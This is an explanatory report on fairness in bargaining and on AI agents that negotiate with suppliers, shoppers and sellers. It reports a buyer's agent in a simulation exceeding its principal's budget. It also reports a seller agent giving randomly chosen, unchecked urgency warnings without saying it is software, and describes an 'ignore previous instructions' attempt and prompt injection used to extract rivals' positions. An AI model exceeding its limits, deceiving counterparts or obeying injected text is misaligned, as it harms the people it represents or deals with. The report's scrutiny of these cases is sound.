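# Fairness standards for AI agents that bargain with people in real markets

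## How bargaining works and what fairness means in it

Bargaining is how two parties settle the terms of a deal when no fixed price binds them. People bargain over used cars, rents, wages, supply contracts and insurance claims. In some of these bargains, one side now uses an AI agent, which is software built on an AI model that makes and answers offers on someone's behalf without needing approval for each step. The person or firm the agent bargains for is its principal, and the person it bargains with is its counterpart. Any standard for how an agent should treat its counterpart has to start from ideas that economists developed by watching people bargain with each other.

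### One sale

Suppose the seller of a secondhand bicycle would accept no less than $60, and the buyer would pay no more than $100. These are their reservation prices, the worst prices at which each is still better off in money terms dealing than walking away. The $40 difference is the gains from trade. The agreed price determines how they split the $40 but doesn't change the total. At $80 each side gains $20, while at $95 the seller gains $35 and the buyer $5.

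Reservation prices depend heavily on each party's outside option, which is what that party can do if the talks fail. The seller might accept $60 because a bicycle shop has offered that much. If a neighbour then offers $75, the seller's reservation price rises to $75 and the gains from trade with the original buyer shrink to $25, even though neither the bicycle nor the buyer has changed.

Neither party normally knows the other's figure, so they trade offers. The first offer marks one end of the range under discussion, and a sensible bargainer leaves room to move. Each later step towards the other side is a concession. Suppose the seller asks $120, the buyer answers with $70, and the seller comes down to $95. The seller would still take seven-eighths of the gains at that price, even though a $25 concession looks generous.

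### The ultimatum game

Economists study how people divide gains in a much simpler setting, the ultimatum game. An experimenter gives two strangers a sum of money to divide. One of them, the proposer, names a split, and the other, the responder, accepts or refuses it. They each receive the amount the proposer named if the responder accepts, and nothing otherwise. The responder cannot make a counteroffer. The bicycle sale would work the same way if the seller named one price and left for good if the buyer refused, and both knew that $40 was at stake.

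If both players care only about money, the outcome can be predicted by reasoning backwards from the last move. The responder accepts any positive offer because it is better than nothing. The proposer foresees this and offers the smallest possible amount, so the bicycle sells for $99.99. A responder could vow in advance to refuse anything under half, and a proposer who believed the vow would do best to offer half. *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) shows that, with such threats, any division can be an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone. The standard prediction excludes these other equilibria because a responder who cares only about money would have no reason to carry out the threat after receiving a low offer.

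Werner Güth, newly a professor in Cologne, started the first experiments with 1,000 marks that he received in 1977 from the organisers of a workshop for game theorists and social psychologists. In *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*, Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982) had players divide sums of 4 to 10 marks. Falk gives the results in the lecture slides *Experimental and behavioral economics*. The average offer was 37% of the sum, and 7 of the 21 proposers offered exactly half. When the players came back a week later, the average fell to 32%, only two proposers offered half, and responders refused 5 of the 21 offers, giving up real money. Experience had made the proposers greedier, but they still offered far more than the theory predicted.

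The pattern has held up across many experiments. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found an average offer of 40.4% and an average refusal rate of 16.2%. *Ultimatum game* (Tisserand) later pooled 97 observations and found a weighted average offer of 42.3%. According to Güth and Kocher, responders almost always accept offers of 40 to 50%, accept less often as offers shrink, and accept hardly any offer below 20%. In the bicycle sale, a 20% share for the buyer corresponds to a price of $92.

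Half of the pooled experiments involved $10 or less, and people may be more willing to refuse an offer when they have little to lose. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that responders do refuse less often when the sum is larger, but proposers barely change their offers. Moving from the smallest sum in the data to the largest, which was worth more than a sixth of the country's annual income per head, lowered the predicted offer by less than six percentage points. Average offers in single studies ranged from 26% in the Peruvian Amazon to 51% in Japan, but the systematic differences between regions were in how responders behaved, not in what proposers offered.

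A near-equal offer does not prove that the proposer is fair-minded. Güth and Kocher note that the offer that earns a proposer the most money, after accounting for the chance of refusal, is between 40% and 50%. A purely selfish proposer who cannot tell one responder from another would therefore behave much like a fair one.

### Why people refuse

Refusing an offer costs the responder money, and people do it too regularly for confusion to be the explanation. One motive is a dislike of unequal shares. Responders compare what they would get with what the proposer would keep, and they resent getting much less. Economists model this by subtracting a penalty for inequality from a person's money. The dislike can lead people to refuse even splits that favor them. CORE Econ's textbook section *Fair farmers, self-interested students* describes experiments in Papua New Guinea in which responders commonly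 refused offers of more than half, because the split was unequal or because so large a gift would leave them with a debt that was hard to repay.

People may consider an uneven split fair when one side has paid for or worked for a larger share. In the standard game, players divide money that neither has earned. Güth and Kocher describe an experiment in which players first bid for their roles at auction, and proposers paid about twice as much as responders. Equal splits almost vanished, and responders ended up with around a third of the money. A seller who has spent a weekend rebuilding the bicycle's gears might likewise feel entitled to more than $20 of the $40, and the buyer might agree.

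Responders also punish what they take to be bad intent. The best evidence comes from an experiment by Conrads and Irlenbusch, described by Güth and Kocher, in which the proposer could remain ignorant of how much the responder would receive. Responders accepted almost every offer. The proposer's ignorance does not make a poor share any larger, so much of what people refuse in the ordinary game must be the proposer's choice to give them one. Anger plays some part. Responders refused fewer unfair offers when experimenters made them wait before answering. They refused more under time pressure, at least until they had some practice.

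Someone may also turn down $2 out of $40 out of self-respect, because taking it feels like agreeing to count for that little. This motive is plausible but hard to isolate, because a refusal in the ordinary game also punishes the proposer and leaves both players equal at zero. A variant called the impunity game comes closer to separating these motives. In it, a responder who refuses gives up only their own share, and the proposer keeps the rest and learns of the refusal. Refusing makes the shares more unequal and costs the proposer nothing, so a responder who refuses is either protecting their dignity or protesting. The case for self-respect as a separate motive rests more on this kind of reasoning than on measurement.

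### Two different limits

A person therefore brings two limits to a bargain. The reservation price concerns only money. The acceptance threshold is the smallest share of the gains that the person will accept, and it is often above zero because people care about fairness.

Suppose the buyer will not accept less than a quarter of the gains. If she knows the seller would take $60, the most she will pay is 100 − 0.25 × (100 − 60), or $90. She will refuse to pay $93 even though doing so would leave her $7 better off. If the seller has the same threshold, he will not go below $70, and the range of possible prices narrows from $60–$100 to $70–$90. If each feels entitled to 60% of the gains, no price satisfies both, and they miss a sale that would have benefited both.

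The two limits also respond differently to information. Suppose the buyer comes to believe, wrongly, that the seller cannot go below $80. Her reservation price is still $100, but she now thinks there is only $20 to divide. A quarter of that is $5, so she will pay up to $95. She is applying the same standard of fairness to a false figure, and the error costs her up to $5.

### What changes in a market

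Both players in the ultimatum game know the sum being divided, but neither side in a market usually does. This weakens the effect of fairness on the result, because people can only insist on a fair share of something whose size they can judge. In the experiment reported in *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed*, the buyer always knew the item's value to them and the seller always knew their own cost; the researchers varied whether each also knew the other's figure. Outcomes were more unequal when one side did not know the size of the gains, and more unequal still when neither did. Consistent with this, Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Social comparisons in ultimatum bargaining*, found that telling responders the size of the sum, or the average offer from other proposers, raised both offers and refusals.

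Deals also fail because the parties don't know how much they could gain from trading. In *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*, a study of bargaining over more than 25 million eBay listings, about a third of the exchanges ended in immediate agreement, and most of the rest ended in delayed agreement or no deal. Freyberger and Larsen (2024), in *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets*, put the rate of impasse for the median eBay product at 37%. Communication makes breakdown less likely. In May 2016, eBay's German site began to let desktop users attach a message to an offer. Mobile users couldn't, so they served as a comparison group. Backus, Blake and colleagues (2023), in *Communication, Learning, and Bargaining Breakdown*, estimate that the rate of breakdown fell by 14% among those who used the option. Users adopted the feature at once, but the benefit took time to appear.

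Competition affects the outcome of bargaining more than talk does. When several proposers compete for one responder in the laboratory, the responder takes the best offer and ends up with nearly everything. If several responders compete instead, the one willing to accept the least gets the deal, and the proposer keeps well over half. Güth and Kocher suggest that people insist less on equality once somebody is bound to get nothing anyway. If a second buyer were willing to pay $95 for the bicycle, the price would rise above $95, and the first buyer would have little ground for complaint against the seller.

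Bargainers in markets may also meet again, which gives them a reason to refuse a poor offer today in the hope of a better one next time. Laboratory experimenters usually remove that reason by changing the pairs each round. Even so, practice does not reliably teach people to make or accept low offers. Oosterbeek and colleagues found somewhat lower offers from experienced players, but in a 100-round experiment that Güth and Kocher cite, proposers quickly came to offer an equal share and responders to demand it.

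### Splitting the difference

It is not obvious what real bargainers could be fair about if they cannot see the gains. The best answer comes from offer-by-offer records of complete negotiations. *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining* (Keniston, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) uses such records from seven very different markets. The bargainers included professional car dealers and governments. In Jaipur, hired passengers haggled with rickshaw drivers who did not know they were part of an experiment, and the passengers kept any money they did not spend on fares.

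To compare bargaining over rupees with bargaining over tariffs, Keniston and colleagues gave each offer a concession weight, which is the distance a bargainer has moved from their own last offer divided by the gap between that offer and the other side's latest one. A weight of 0 means no movement, and 1 means accepting the other side's offer. The bicycle seller who goes from $120 to $95 in reply to $70 has moved 25 out of 50, a weight of 0.5. Average weights were mostly below 0.5, meaning that people tended to stay nearer their own last offer. But in every market the offers bunched at exactly 0.5, halfway between the last two offers.

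| Market | Negotiations | Offers exactly halfway | Added chance of acceptance (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used cars between businesses, US | 21,734 | 18% | 12.0 |
| Insurance injury claims, US | 74,356 | 4% | 21.9 |
| Street game show, Spain | 204 | 14% | 15.1 |
| Rickshaw rides, Jaipur | 2,058 | 19% | 5.7 (not significant) |
| Houses, Colorado | 176 | 8% | 15.8 (not significant) |
| Import tariffs, 1950–51 | 44,048 | 17% | 6.8 |
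| eBay | 6,976,776 | 12% | 8.5 |

The last column compares halfway offers with other offers after adjusting for the size of the concession. People were more likely to accept a halfway offer than one slightly better for them, which is hard to explain if they cared only about money. The published version, *Splitting the Difference in Incomplete-Information Bargaining* (Keniston, Larsen and colleagues, 2024), also reports that a halfway offer is less likely to make the other side walk out and, if bargaining continues, more likely to be followed by another halfway offer. Splitting the difference is only a convention, since most offers in each of the seven markets were not halfway.

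Splitting the difference is consistent with game theory, but game theory doesn't predict it. Keniston and colleagues construct an equilibrium in which fully rational players always split the difference, but there are infinitely many other equilibria in which they don't. They find a simpler explanation more convincing, in which bargainers draw conclusions only from the offers the other side has rejected. If a buyer has refused to pay $120 for the bicycle and the seller has refused to accept $70, she can claim that it is worth at most $120 to her, and he can claim that he needs at least $70, without contradicting anything they have done. Neither can see the actual gains from trade, so they treat the gap between $70 and $120 as the gains, and splitting it in half looks like an equal division.

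The real gains lie between $60 and $100, so splitting the difference between the last two offers divides them equally only if those offers are equally far from $80. Here the offers are $70 and $120, which puts the midpoint at $95. Had the seller asked for $130, the midpoint would have been $100, leaving the buyer with nothing. Keniston and colleagues found sellers less willing to split the difference after an extremely low bid, which suggests some protection against extreme offers, but an asking price of $120 is not outlandish. As far as the buyer can tell, the seller met her halfway, yet at $95 she receives only an eighth of the gains, a share that responders in the laboratory almost always refuse.

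## Where AI agents already bargain with people

Most of the AI agents known to bargain with people work for businesses. These agents buy from suppliers, sell furniture and mattresses, and answer buyers on a second-hand marketplace. A smaller number haggle for consumers. The business or consumer an agent represents usually sets a limit that the other party cannot see. Almost all the published results come from the companies that make or use the agents.

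### From the buyer's limits to a signed contract

Large companies rarely bargain with their smaller suppliers, who usually get standard terms to accept or refuse. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation*, a company's major suppliers typically make up 20% of the total and account for 80% of its purchasing budget. Pactum, a startup based in California and Estonia, sells an AI agent that bargains with the smaller suppliers by typed chat. Walmart began a pilot around 2020. Pactum's *Enterprise procurement, already autonomous* now lists more than 50 large companies as customers, including Honeywell and the German retailer Otto Group.

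Martin Rand, Pactum's co-founder, told Retail Dive that about three analysts spend a week or more interviewing a client's staff before the agent negotiates. They use the answers to build what Pactum calls a value function, which sets out how much each contract term is worth to the client. Kahn (2021), in *This A.I. startup is saving Walmart and other big companies millions*, reports that the analysts ask what the client wants on price, delivery, payment dates and quality guarantees, which of these it would trade for another, and which limits the agent may never exceed. A client might decide, for example, to pay a supplier sooner in return for a discount. The agent can concede only what the client has approved in advance. Anything else goes to a human buyer, according to Pactum's *Can AI Really Negotiate?* (2026).

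Rand demonstrated the next steps with an imaginary cheese maker who sells a grocer $100,000 of cheese a year and hasn't spoken to it for five years. She receives an email, follows a link to a chat window and accepts the terms of service. The agent tells her that she delivers on time 29% more often than her competitors but is 39% less profitable for the grocer. It suggests she could sell in 200 stores instead of 160, and asks what she would like to change in her contract. She asks to pay rebates once a year instead of monthly. The agent asks for an 8.7% discount in return, and she offers 3%. It lowers its request, but not enough for a deal, and asks what else she could offer. She agrees to wait 60 days for payment instead of 30, the agent lowers its request to 4.8%, and she accepts. In a real negotiation, the contract then goes straight to electronic signature, according to Pactum's *The Procurement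 Campaign That Gets You Better Commercial Terms* (2026).

On the discount alone, the grocer conceded 3.9 percentage points and the cheese maker only 1.8. But the cheese maker also gave a month's credit, and she can't tell whether the grocer ever needed 8.7%. She is like the bicycle buyer, who saw the price fall by $25 but didn't know the lowest price the seller would accept.

Suppliers know they are dealing with software, and in Rand's demonstration they could ask for a human buyer. The agent uses some of a trained negotiator's techniques, such as repeating back what people have written so that they feel listened to. It also improves with use. Rand compared each negotiation to an A/B test, which tries two versions to see which works better. A company that runs thousands of these tests learns a lot about what suppliers will accept, while each supplier sees only one conversation.

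Accounts differ on whether a person approves the final deal. Revilla and Saenz write in *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (2025) that Walmart's system settles restocking terms for frequently bought, low-margin goods without human approval, while a human expert approves each agreement at the shipping company Maersk. In *Negotiating with a robot*, an article from the Dutch research institute CWI, the negotiation researcher Tim Baarslag says that a human has the final say at companies using such software. The article describes an earlier stage at Walmart, when the agent bought things like shopping carts and office supplies, so the practice may have changed.

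### What the buyer gains and the supplier gives up

In January 2023 Pactum announced that its agent had closed deals with 68% of the Walmart suppliers it approached, saving Walmart 3% on average. Rand told Kahn in 2021 that a large customer like Walmart gained between 2.8% and 6.8% in profitability on each deal, and MIT Sloan Management Review puts Walmart's average savings at 7% to 10%. The figures may differ because they cover different years, countries and types of contract, or because they use different baselines. A saving measured against a contract that nobody has reviewed for five years will look larger than one measured against what a human buyer would have achieved.

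Walmart also used the agent to delay its payments. According to Pactum's *Campaigns Agents*, suppliers agreed to wait an average of 35 days longer. Pactum puts the share that agreed at 72% in one paragraph and 68% in another, and says 35% to 55% of suppliers typically agree in its campaigns.

Later payment costs a supplier money. If all the customers of a firm with sales of $100,000 a year paid 35 days later, they would owe it about $9,600 more at any given time. If the firm borrows at 10% to cover the gap, it pays about $960 a year in interest, or nearly 1% of its sales. Walmart can probably borrow more cheaply than a small cheese maker. If so, the delay costs the supplier more than it earns Walmart, and the total gains from trade shrink. Pactum's agent can offer early payment in return for a discount, which helps a supplier that needs cash but charges it for something it may previously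 have had for free.

Pactum itself may profit when suppliers concede more. Kahn reports that under one of its two pricing plans in 2021, a client paid $120,000 a year plus 25% of the client's first-year gains, with the annual fee deducted from that share. Under the other plan, a client paid the annual fee plus $600 to $6,500 for each successful negotiation.

### The claim that suppliers prefer the agent

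Pactum's best-known answer to worries about suppliers is that they would rather deal with its agent than with a person. The claim goes back at least to the first year of the Walmart pilot, when a Retail Dive interviewer suggested to Rand that the system looked designed to squeeze suppliers. Rand replied that over 70% of the suppliers who had used it would choose the bot over a human next time.

The reported figure has varied since. Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* cited a Bloomberg figure of roughly 75% in 2023. Pactum reported 85% in April 2026 and 82% that July, the latter in connection with Walmart's campaign on payment terms. Procurement Magazine (2026) made a stronger claim, that 80% both preferred the experience and considered the outcome fair. These figures may come from separate surveys, but Pactum gives no sample size, response rate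 or question wording for either of its own.

In a survey reported by MIT Sloan Management Review, 67% of Walmart's suppliers found the system easy to use, and 83% liked being able to make a counteroffer. Pactum's January 2023 announcement gives 83% for both.

Even if the 82% figure is accurate, it is weak evidence of whether suppliers got a fair share. Rand explained the preference by saying that these suppliers would not normally get any of a buyer's time, so they are comparing the agent with a hurried conversation or with none. Suppliers who ignored the invitation had no experience of the agent to report. A supplier can also enjoy an unhurried chat but get only a small share of the gains, particularly when it doesn't know how large they were. Thunderbird School of Global Management's *Pactum's AI Contract Negotiations*, a teaching case on the Walmart and Maersk pilots, describes efficiency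 gains and cost savings but also difficulty maintaining supplier relationships.

### How hard the agent pushes

Herold, Heller and colleagues (2025) provide independent evidence in *Brave new procurement deals*. They ran three experiments, two in a laboratory with business undergraduates and one online with professional negotiators. Participants played the supplier in a simulated negotiation, and a custom chatbot based on ChatGPT played the buyer. The researchers instructed the chatbot to be either competitive or collaborative.

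The competitive chatbot won bigger discounts and better payment terms, and finished sooner. Participants trusted the collaborative one more, felt more satisfied with the outcome and were more willing to deal with it again. They also tended to mirror the competitive chatbot by using more insistent and intimidating language. Herold and colleagues found no significant evidence that it mattered whether the item was a routine purchase or a bottleneck item (one that is hard to obtain elsewhere).

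A company that judges its agent by savings alone would therefore choose the competitive version. The damage to trust would appear later, if suppliers raised prices or left. A small supplier whose largest customer is Walmart may not be able to do either. The experiments show that suppliers' feelings depend on the instructions the principal writes. They compared one chatbot with another, so they don't test whether suppliers prefer software to people.

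A company can now write such instructions without hiring a specialist firm. In autumn 2026 the AI company xAI published its instructions for Haggle Bot, an assistant that looks for savings across about 125 of xAI's vendors. *Setting Grok Bot loose on procurement*, xAI's account of the project, credits Haggle Bot with more than $100,000 in direct savings, but hardly any of that came from haggling. Of the $108,368 in savings that xAI itemises, $99,882 came from cancelling unused software. The rest came from an order of office technology that fell from $14,629 to $6,143 after Haggle Bot compared prices at several shops and drafted a request for a discount.

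Haggle Bot isn't quite an AI agent in the sense used so far, because a person must approve every message to a vendor, but its instructions show what a principal might tell an agent to do. They are a template for other companies to adapt. In the sample settings, the opening bid is 5% to 10% below the company's internal target and never more than 25% below the vendor's latest quote. The bot may justify a request by citing competing bids, market rates or the budget. It must not reveal how much the company uses the product, how urgently it needs a deal, or that it has already decided to renew. Emails go out under an employee's name with "no agent names", so the vendor's salesperson would have no reason to suspect that software had planned the negotiation.

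### Haggling in online shops

Nibble, a British startup founded in 2020, sells online shops a chatbot that haggles with customers. It takes 2% of the sales the chatbot helps to make. The furniture retailer Industry West put the chatbot on 70% to 80% of its products, behind a button labelled as a chatbot for negotiating the price, so shoppers know what they are talking to. Industry West sets a maximum discount for each product and does not publish these limits. Shoppers who agree on a price with the bot get a discount code that expires within 48 hours.

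Ian Leslie, Industry West's chief marketing officer, told Digital Commerce 360 that 28% of shoppers who start to haggle reach an agreement, and 11% of those go on to buy. That means about 31 of every 1,000 hagglers make a purchase. Leslie was pleased with the engagement, but the figures don't show that Nibble raised sales. Some of those buyers might have paid full price, and Industry West reported no comparison with similar shoppers who never saw the button.

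The average discount shoppers negotiated with Nibble was also smaller than the 20% that Industry West's website offered first-time customers in exchange for an email address. Shoppers who knew about that offer could use it as an outside option and push for more. One held out for 20.6%, and Leslie was happy to give the extra 0.6% to gain a sale. He hoped eventually to cut the email offer to 10% and let Nibble go as high as 15% to 20%. Haggling would then be the main way to get a good price, which would benefit people confident enough to keep asking.

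Nibble drew wider attention in July 2024, when the software engineer George McGowan used it to buy a mattress from the British company Eve Sleep. *To get a discount from this mattress company, you have to negotiate* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reports that McGowan got the price down from £940 to £870, a discount of about 7%. Others then tried it and compared results, and one got the price down to £862. McGowan expected people to start sharing guides to getting the best price, which could change how shoppers bargain. Bohnet and Zeckhauser's responders refused more often once they knew the average offer, and a shopper who has seen £862 online may likewise refuse £900.

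Some critics quoted in 404 Media's *AI Hell Is Begging a Chatbot for a $5 Discount* called the idea dystopian. Nibble's co-founder Jamie Ettedgui answered that online shops already charge people different prices through voucher codes, which only some customers have. He has a point, since a shopper without a code pays more for no good reason. But a voucher gives everyone who finds it the same discount, regardless of how much each person seems willing to pay.

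### Selling second-hand goods

On Xianyu, Alibaba's Chinese second-hand marketplace, the principal is usually an ordinary person with something to sell. Sellers lose sales when they are too busy to reply to a buyer or when they bargain badly. *FishBargain* (Kong, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that Alibaba built to answer buyers for them, which thousands of sellers have tried. The agent aims for the highest possible price and uses a minimum price for each item.

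To write a reply, FishBargain first works out the buyer's offer, even when it is phrased as a request for 20% off. A second component chooses an action, such as making a counteroffer or refusing to go lower, taking into account what the buyer might do next. The system then picks a persuasive technique at random, such as offering free shipping, joking or complaining to win sympathy, comparing the item with others on the market, or creating urgency by warning that it may sell out soon or rise in price. If the action calls for a price, the system draws one at random from a range that depends on the buyer's latest offer and the seller's bottom price. Finally, a language model writes the message.

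The agent chooses its technique at random, so it can warn that an item may sell out even if no one else wants it. Kong and colleagues describe no check on whether such warnings are true and mention no notice telling buyers that software is answering.

The researchers tested the system by adding each component separately to a basic version, then combining them all. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to judge from the conversations whether the two sides had made a deal and at what price.

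| Version | Deals reached | Price achieved, from bottom price (0%) to asking price (100%) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 55.3% | 4.8% |
| With price tracking | 68.2% | 14.9% |
| With choice of action | 56.1% | 11.3% |
| With persuasive techniques | 59.6% | 9.6% |
| With anticipation of the buyer | 60.8% | 11.7% |
| All components | 69.3% | 15.4% |

The last column uses Kong and colleagues' formula, in which a higher figure is better for the seller, although their text describes it as better for the buyer. If the bicycle were listed at $120 with a bottom price of $60, the basic version's average would correspond to a sale at about $63 and the full system's to about $69, both much closer to the seller's minimum than to the asking price.

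Most of the improvement came from keeping track of the buyer's offers. Once the system could do that, the other components together raised the share of deals by only 1.1 percentage points. On these figures, Xianyu could drop the warnings about items selling out and sellers would lose very few deals. The evidence is limited because an AI model scored the deals and the team that built the agent ran the test.

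An independent field trial on Xianyu looks at the other side of the market. Deng (2026), in *AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, registered a plan for 100 participants to contact real sellers about 2,000 items and bargain over the price. A computer assigns each contact to one of four conditions, with 500 contacts in each:

- The participant bargains without AI.
- AI supplies information, and the participant writes the messages.
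- AI supplies information and writes messages, which the participant sends unchanged.
- AI supplies information and writes messages, which the participant may edit.

The third condition comes closest to an AI agent. Comparing it with the others should show whether buyers gain from better information or from letting the AI speak for them. Alibaba's test could not separate these two effects for sellers. The main outcomes are whether the seller makes any concession and how far the price falls. The registration includes no measure of how sellers feel about the exchange. The trial was due to end on 31 May 2026, but the registry entry, last updated in February 2026, lists it as ongoing and gives no results.

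China Daily reported in November 2025 that 45 million people used Xianyu's AI tools, though that figure covers search, pricing advice and other services as well as bargaining.

### Refunds and complaints

There is little public evidence of AI agents bargaining over refunds, compensation or discounts for customers who threaten to leave. Many companies use chatbots in customer service, but a chatbot bargains only if it has authority to offer one customer more than another depending on how the conversation goes. Applying a fixed refund policy doesn't qualify. No well-documented case shows who set such an agent's limits, what it could concede or how much customers received.

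The best-known dispute in this area involved wrong information rather than bargaining. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ruled against Air Canada over what Quiroz-Gutierrez calls an unauthorised discount offered by its chatbot. The chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after his trip. The case concerns a company's responsibility for what its software tells people, and it leaves open how an agent should behave when it can choose from a range of settlements.

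The lack of evidence matters because these customers are in a weak position. A mattress shopper who dislikes Nibble's offer can buy from another shop, but a customer seeking a refund has already paid. If the talks fail, the company keeps the money unless the customer complains to someone else or sues. An agent with data on how few customers do either could offer very little.

### Agents that buy for consumers

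Consumers have started using their own agents to bargain, most visibly with car dealers. CarEdge, an American company run by Zach Shefska, launched one in July 2025. A customer pays $40 for a month and specifies the car. The agent contacts dealers from its own email address and phone number and bargains over the price while the customer stays anonymous until ready to buy. Smith (2025) reports in *This 30-year-old CEO says his AI negotiator can successfully haggle* that more than 2,000 customers had paid for it by September 2025.

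Here the agent bargains with a salesperson at a dealership. The aliases hide who the customer is, and Smith does not mention the agent identifying itself as software. A dealer who doesn't know it is software could spend a long time on what looks like an ordinary enquiry. In one case the agent exchanged 13 messages with a dealer to save $1,280 on a Honda Accord. CarEdge does show some concern for dealers' time. Shefska says it charges a fee partly to stop people who are only trying out the technology from flooding dealers with enquiries.

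Shefska says customers save an average of over $1,000 and about five hours of messaging. In one CarEdge example, the price of a Toyota RAV4 fell 4.7%, from $37,356 to $35,600. That discount is relative to the dealer's first quote, which normally leaves room to come down, so a customer who haggled in person might have saved some of the same money. CarEdge has not published a comparison, which makes the time saving easier to believe than the price saving.

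Consumers also need an agent that respects their budget. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a simulated iPhone sale between AI agents in which the buyer wanted to spend $500 and the buyer's agent agreed to pay $900. A company can have specialists build its limits into an agent and test them, but a consumer who pays $40 for a month of service has to trust that the provider has done so.

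### People who take advantage of agents

People also try to trick agents. Before he haggled over the mattress, McGowan told Nibble to ignore its previous instructions and sell it to him for £500, but the bot refused. Other people tried similar tricks that week, and according to Ettedgui none succeeded. But in late 2025, journalists at the Wall Street Journal persuaded an AI agent that ran their office vending machine to give goods away.

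Whether these attempts work depends largely on what sets the price. Industry West authorises a maximum discount for each product, and FishBargain uses a separate component to choose its counteroffers. If software outside the language model enforces the limit, a persuasive customer can move the price only within the range the principal has approved. An agent whose only limit is a written instruction is easier to persuade. It may also give away information, for example to a person who could use prompt injection, which means including text in a message so that the agent treats it as a command. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) describes a competition between AI agents in which one did well by using this technique to get opposing agents to reveal their private negotiating positions.

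Ordinary lies are harder to block. One Industry West customer told Nibble that she already owned four of its bar stools and wanted a fifth for less. The bot gave her a discount within its limits, and Leslie was delighted, because he would have wanted a human employee to do the same. He didn't mention any check of her order history. A customer who lied about owning the stools could have got the same discount, but Industry West would have lost no more than it had agreed to in advance. The cheese maker has no such protection if an agent misleads her about how much of a discount the grocer needs.

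## How people respond to unfair offers from an AI

People refuse low offers from other people for several reasons, and only some of these apply when the offer comes from an AI. A responder who wants to punish bad intent may see none in a machine, and one who resents the proposer's larger share may not mind if no person receives it. But a responder who refuses out of self-respect has much the same reason to refuse an AI as a person. If the first two motives matter most, an AI agent could offer less than a human negotiator and still get a deal.

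In an early experiment in 2003, Sanfey and colleagues found that people reacted worse to low offers from humans than from computers, according to Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*. Their explanation was that a low offer from a computer is less insulting because a computer has no intentions. Experiments with newer AI systems have produced conflicting results.

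### Bargaining with GPT-5.4 in Osaka

Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, had 78 students at the University of Osaka bargain over 100 points in each of ten rounds. They divided the students into three equal groups. Students in the first group bargained with each other. Those in the second bargained with GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, and knew that the model's points would not affect anybody's pay. Those in the third also bargained with GPT-5.4, but the model's points could become another participant's pay.

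The game allows more back-and-forth than the ultimatum game. The first player proposes a split, and if the second player refuses, the second player makes a counteroffer. If the first player refuses that, the first player makes a final offer, and both get nothing if the second player turns it down. Points lose value at each stage. At the second stage, each point is worth 0.6 to the first player and 0.4 to the second, and at the third stage 0.36 and 0.16. Each student received 40 yen a point for one randomly chosen round.

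If both players care only about money, the first player should open by offering about 16 points. The reasoning again runs backwards from the last move:

- At the third stage, the first player could keep nearly all 100 points, worth 36 to him after the delay.
- At the second stage, he would therefore accept 60 points, because 60 × 0.6 = 36. The second player would keep 40, worth 40 × 0.4 = 16 to her.
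- At the first stage, she should therefore accept anything above 16.

Hardly any student opened that low.

| | Against a person | Against GPT-5.4 | Against GPT-5.4, whose points could pay another participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average opening offer by students | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Equal splits among 130 opening offers by students | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| Opening offers below 50 that students accepted | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |
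| Rounds that ended without a deal | 8.5% | 1.9% | 0% |

Students offered the AI 3.5 points less than they offered each other, and far fewer of them proposed an equal split. They may have cared less about being fair to software, but they could have made much the same offer out of self-interest alone. In a separate test, Fu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 every possible opening offer 100 times each. It accepted 30 points 62% of the time and 38 points 98% of the time. When it refused, it usually proposed that the other player take 60 points, worth 36 after the delay. An offer of 38 would therefore earn the proposer about 61 points on average, compared with about 57 for an offer of 30, so a student who knew how the model responded and cared only about money would have offered about 38.

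### Refusing a machine

As responders, the students accepted low offers from GPT-5.4 about as often as low offers from each other. The model opened by offering 40 points in 128 of 130 cases. No responder could earn more by refusing 40, because even if she kept all 100 points at the second stage, they would be worth only 40 to her. The students had passed a quiz on this kind of arithmetic, yet they refused 18 of the model's opening offers. Some evidently had an acceptance threshold above zero and applied it even when the proposer was a machine whose winnings went to nobody.

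By the later rounds, students were accepting nearly all low offers from GPT-5.4 but still refusing some from each other, and the difference had become statistically significant. Fu and colleagues suggest that experience made people more likely to see a low offer from a person as deliberately unfair. The students may also have noticed that refusing had no effect on the model, which had no memory of earlier rounds and opened at 40 almost every time.

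The students' own accounts fit the idea that people retaliate less against a machine. Those who faced GPT-5.4 reported less anger and disappointment than those who faced a person, and fewer of them said they had rejected or retaliated against unfair offers. Garvey, Kim and Duhachek (2022), in *Bad News?*, found that consumers also resisted unfavourable treatment less when it came from an AI, but gave an AI less credit for treating them well. A company that considered only these reactions would use an AI to make its poor offers and a person to make its good ones.

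People may be more willing to refuse unfair offers from an AI if they think it is learning from them. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool found that people playing an ultimatum game gave up money to make an AI fairer when their decisions would train it. A supplier who knew that Pactum's agent improves with use would have a similar reason to refuse a poor offer, but she would bear the whole cost of refusing while other suppliers got most of the benefit.

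GPT-5.4 was also a fairly mild opponent, and a company could instruct its agent to bargain much harder. GPT-5.4 was told to earn as many points as possible, yet it offered 40 when the prediction for players who care only about money was 16. When the researchers asked it in a separate test to explain its opening offers, it mostly wrote about getting the other player to accept quickly and rarely mentioned equality. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How does AI distribute the pie?*, likewise found that language models acting as proposers gave up a large share of the possible payoff, and even more when the responder was human.

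The Osaka results therefore don't show how low an AI agent's offers could go before people rejected them. People almost always accept 40% from another person, so most of the students would probably have accepted it from anyone. An offer of 20% would have been a harder test. At 40%, a student who would refuse anything below 35% responds the same way as one who would take 5%.

### When the AI's earnings go to a person

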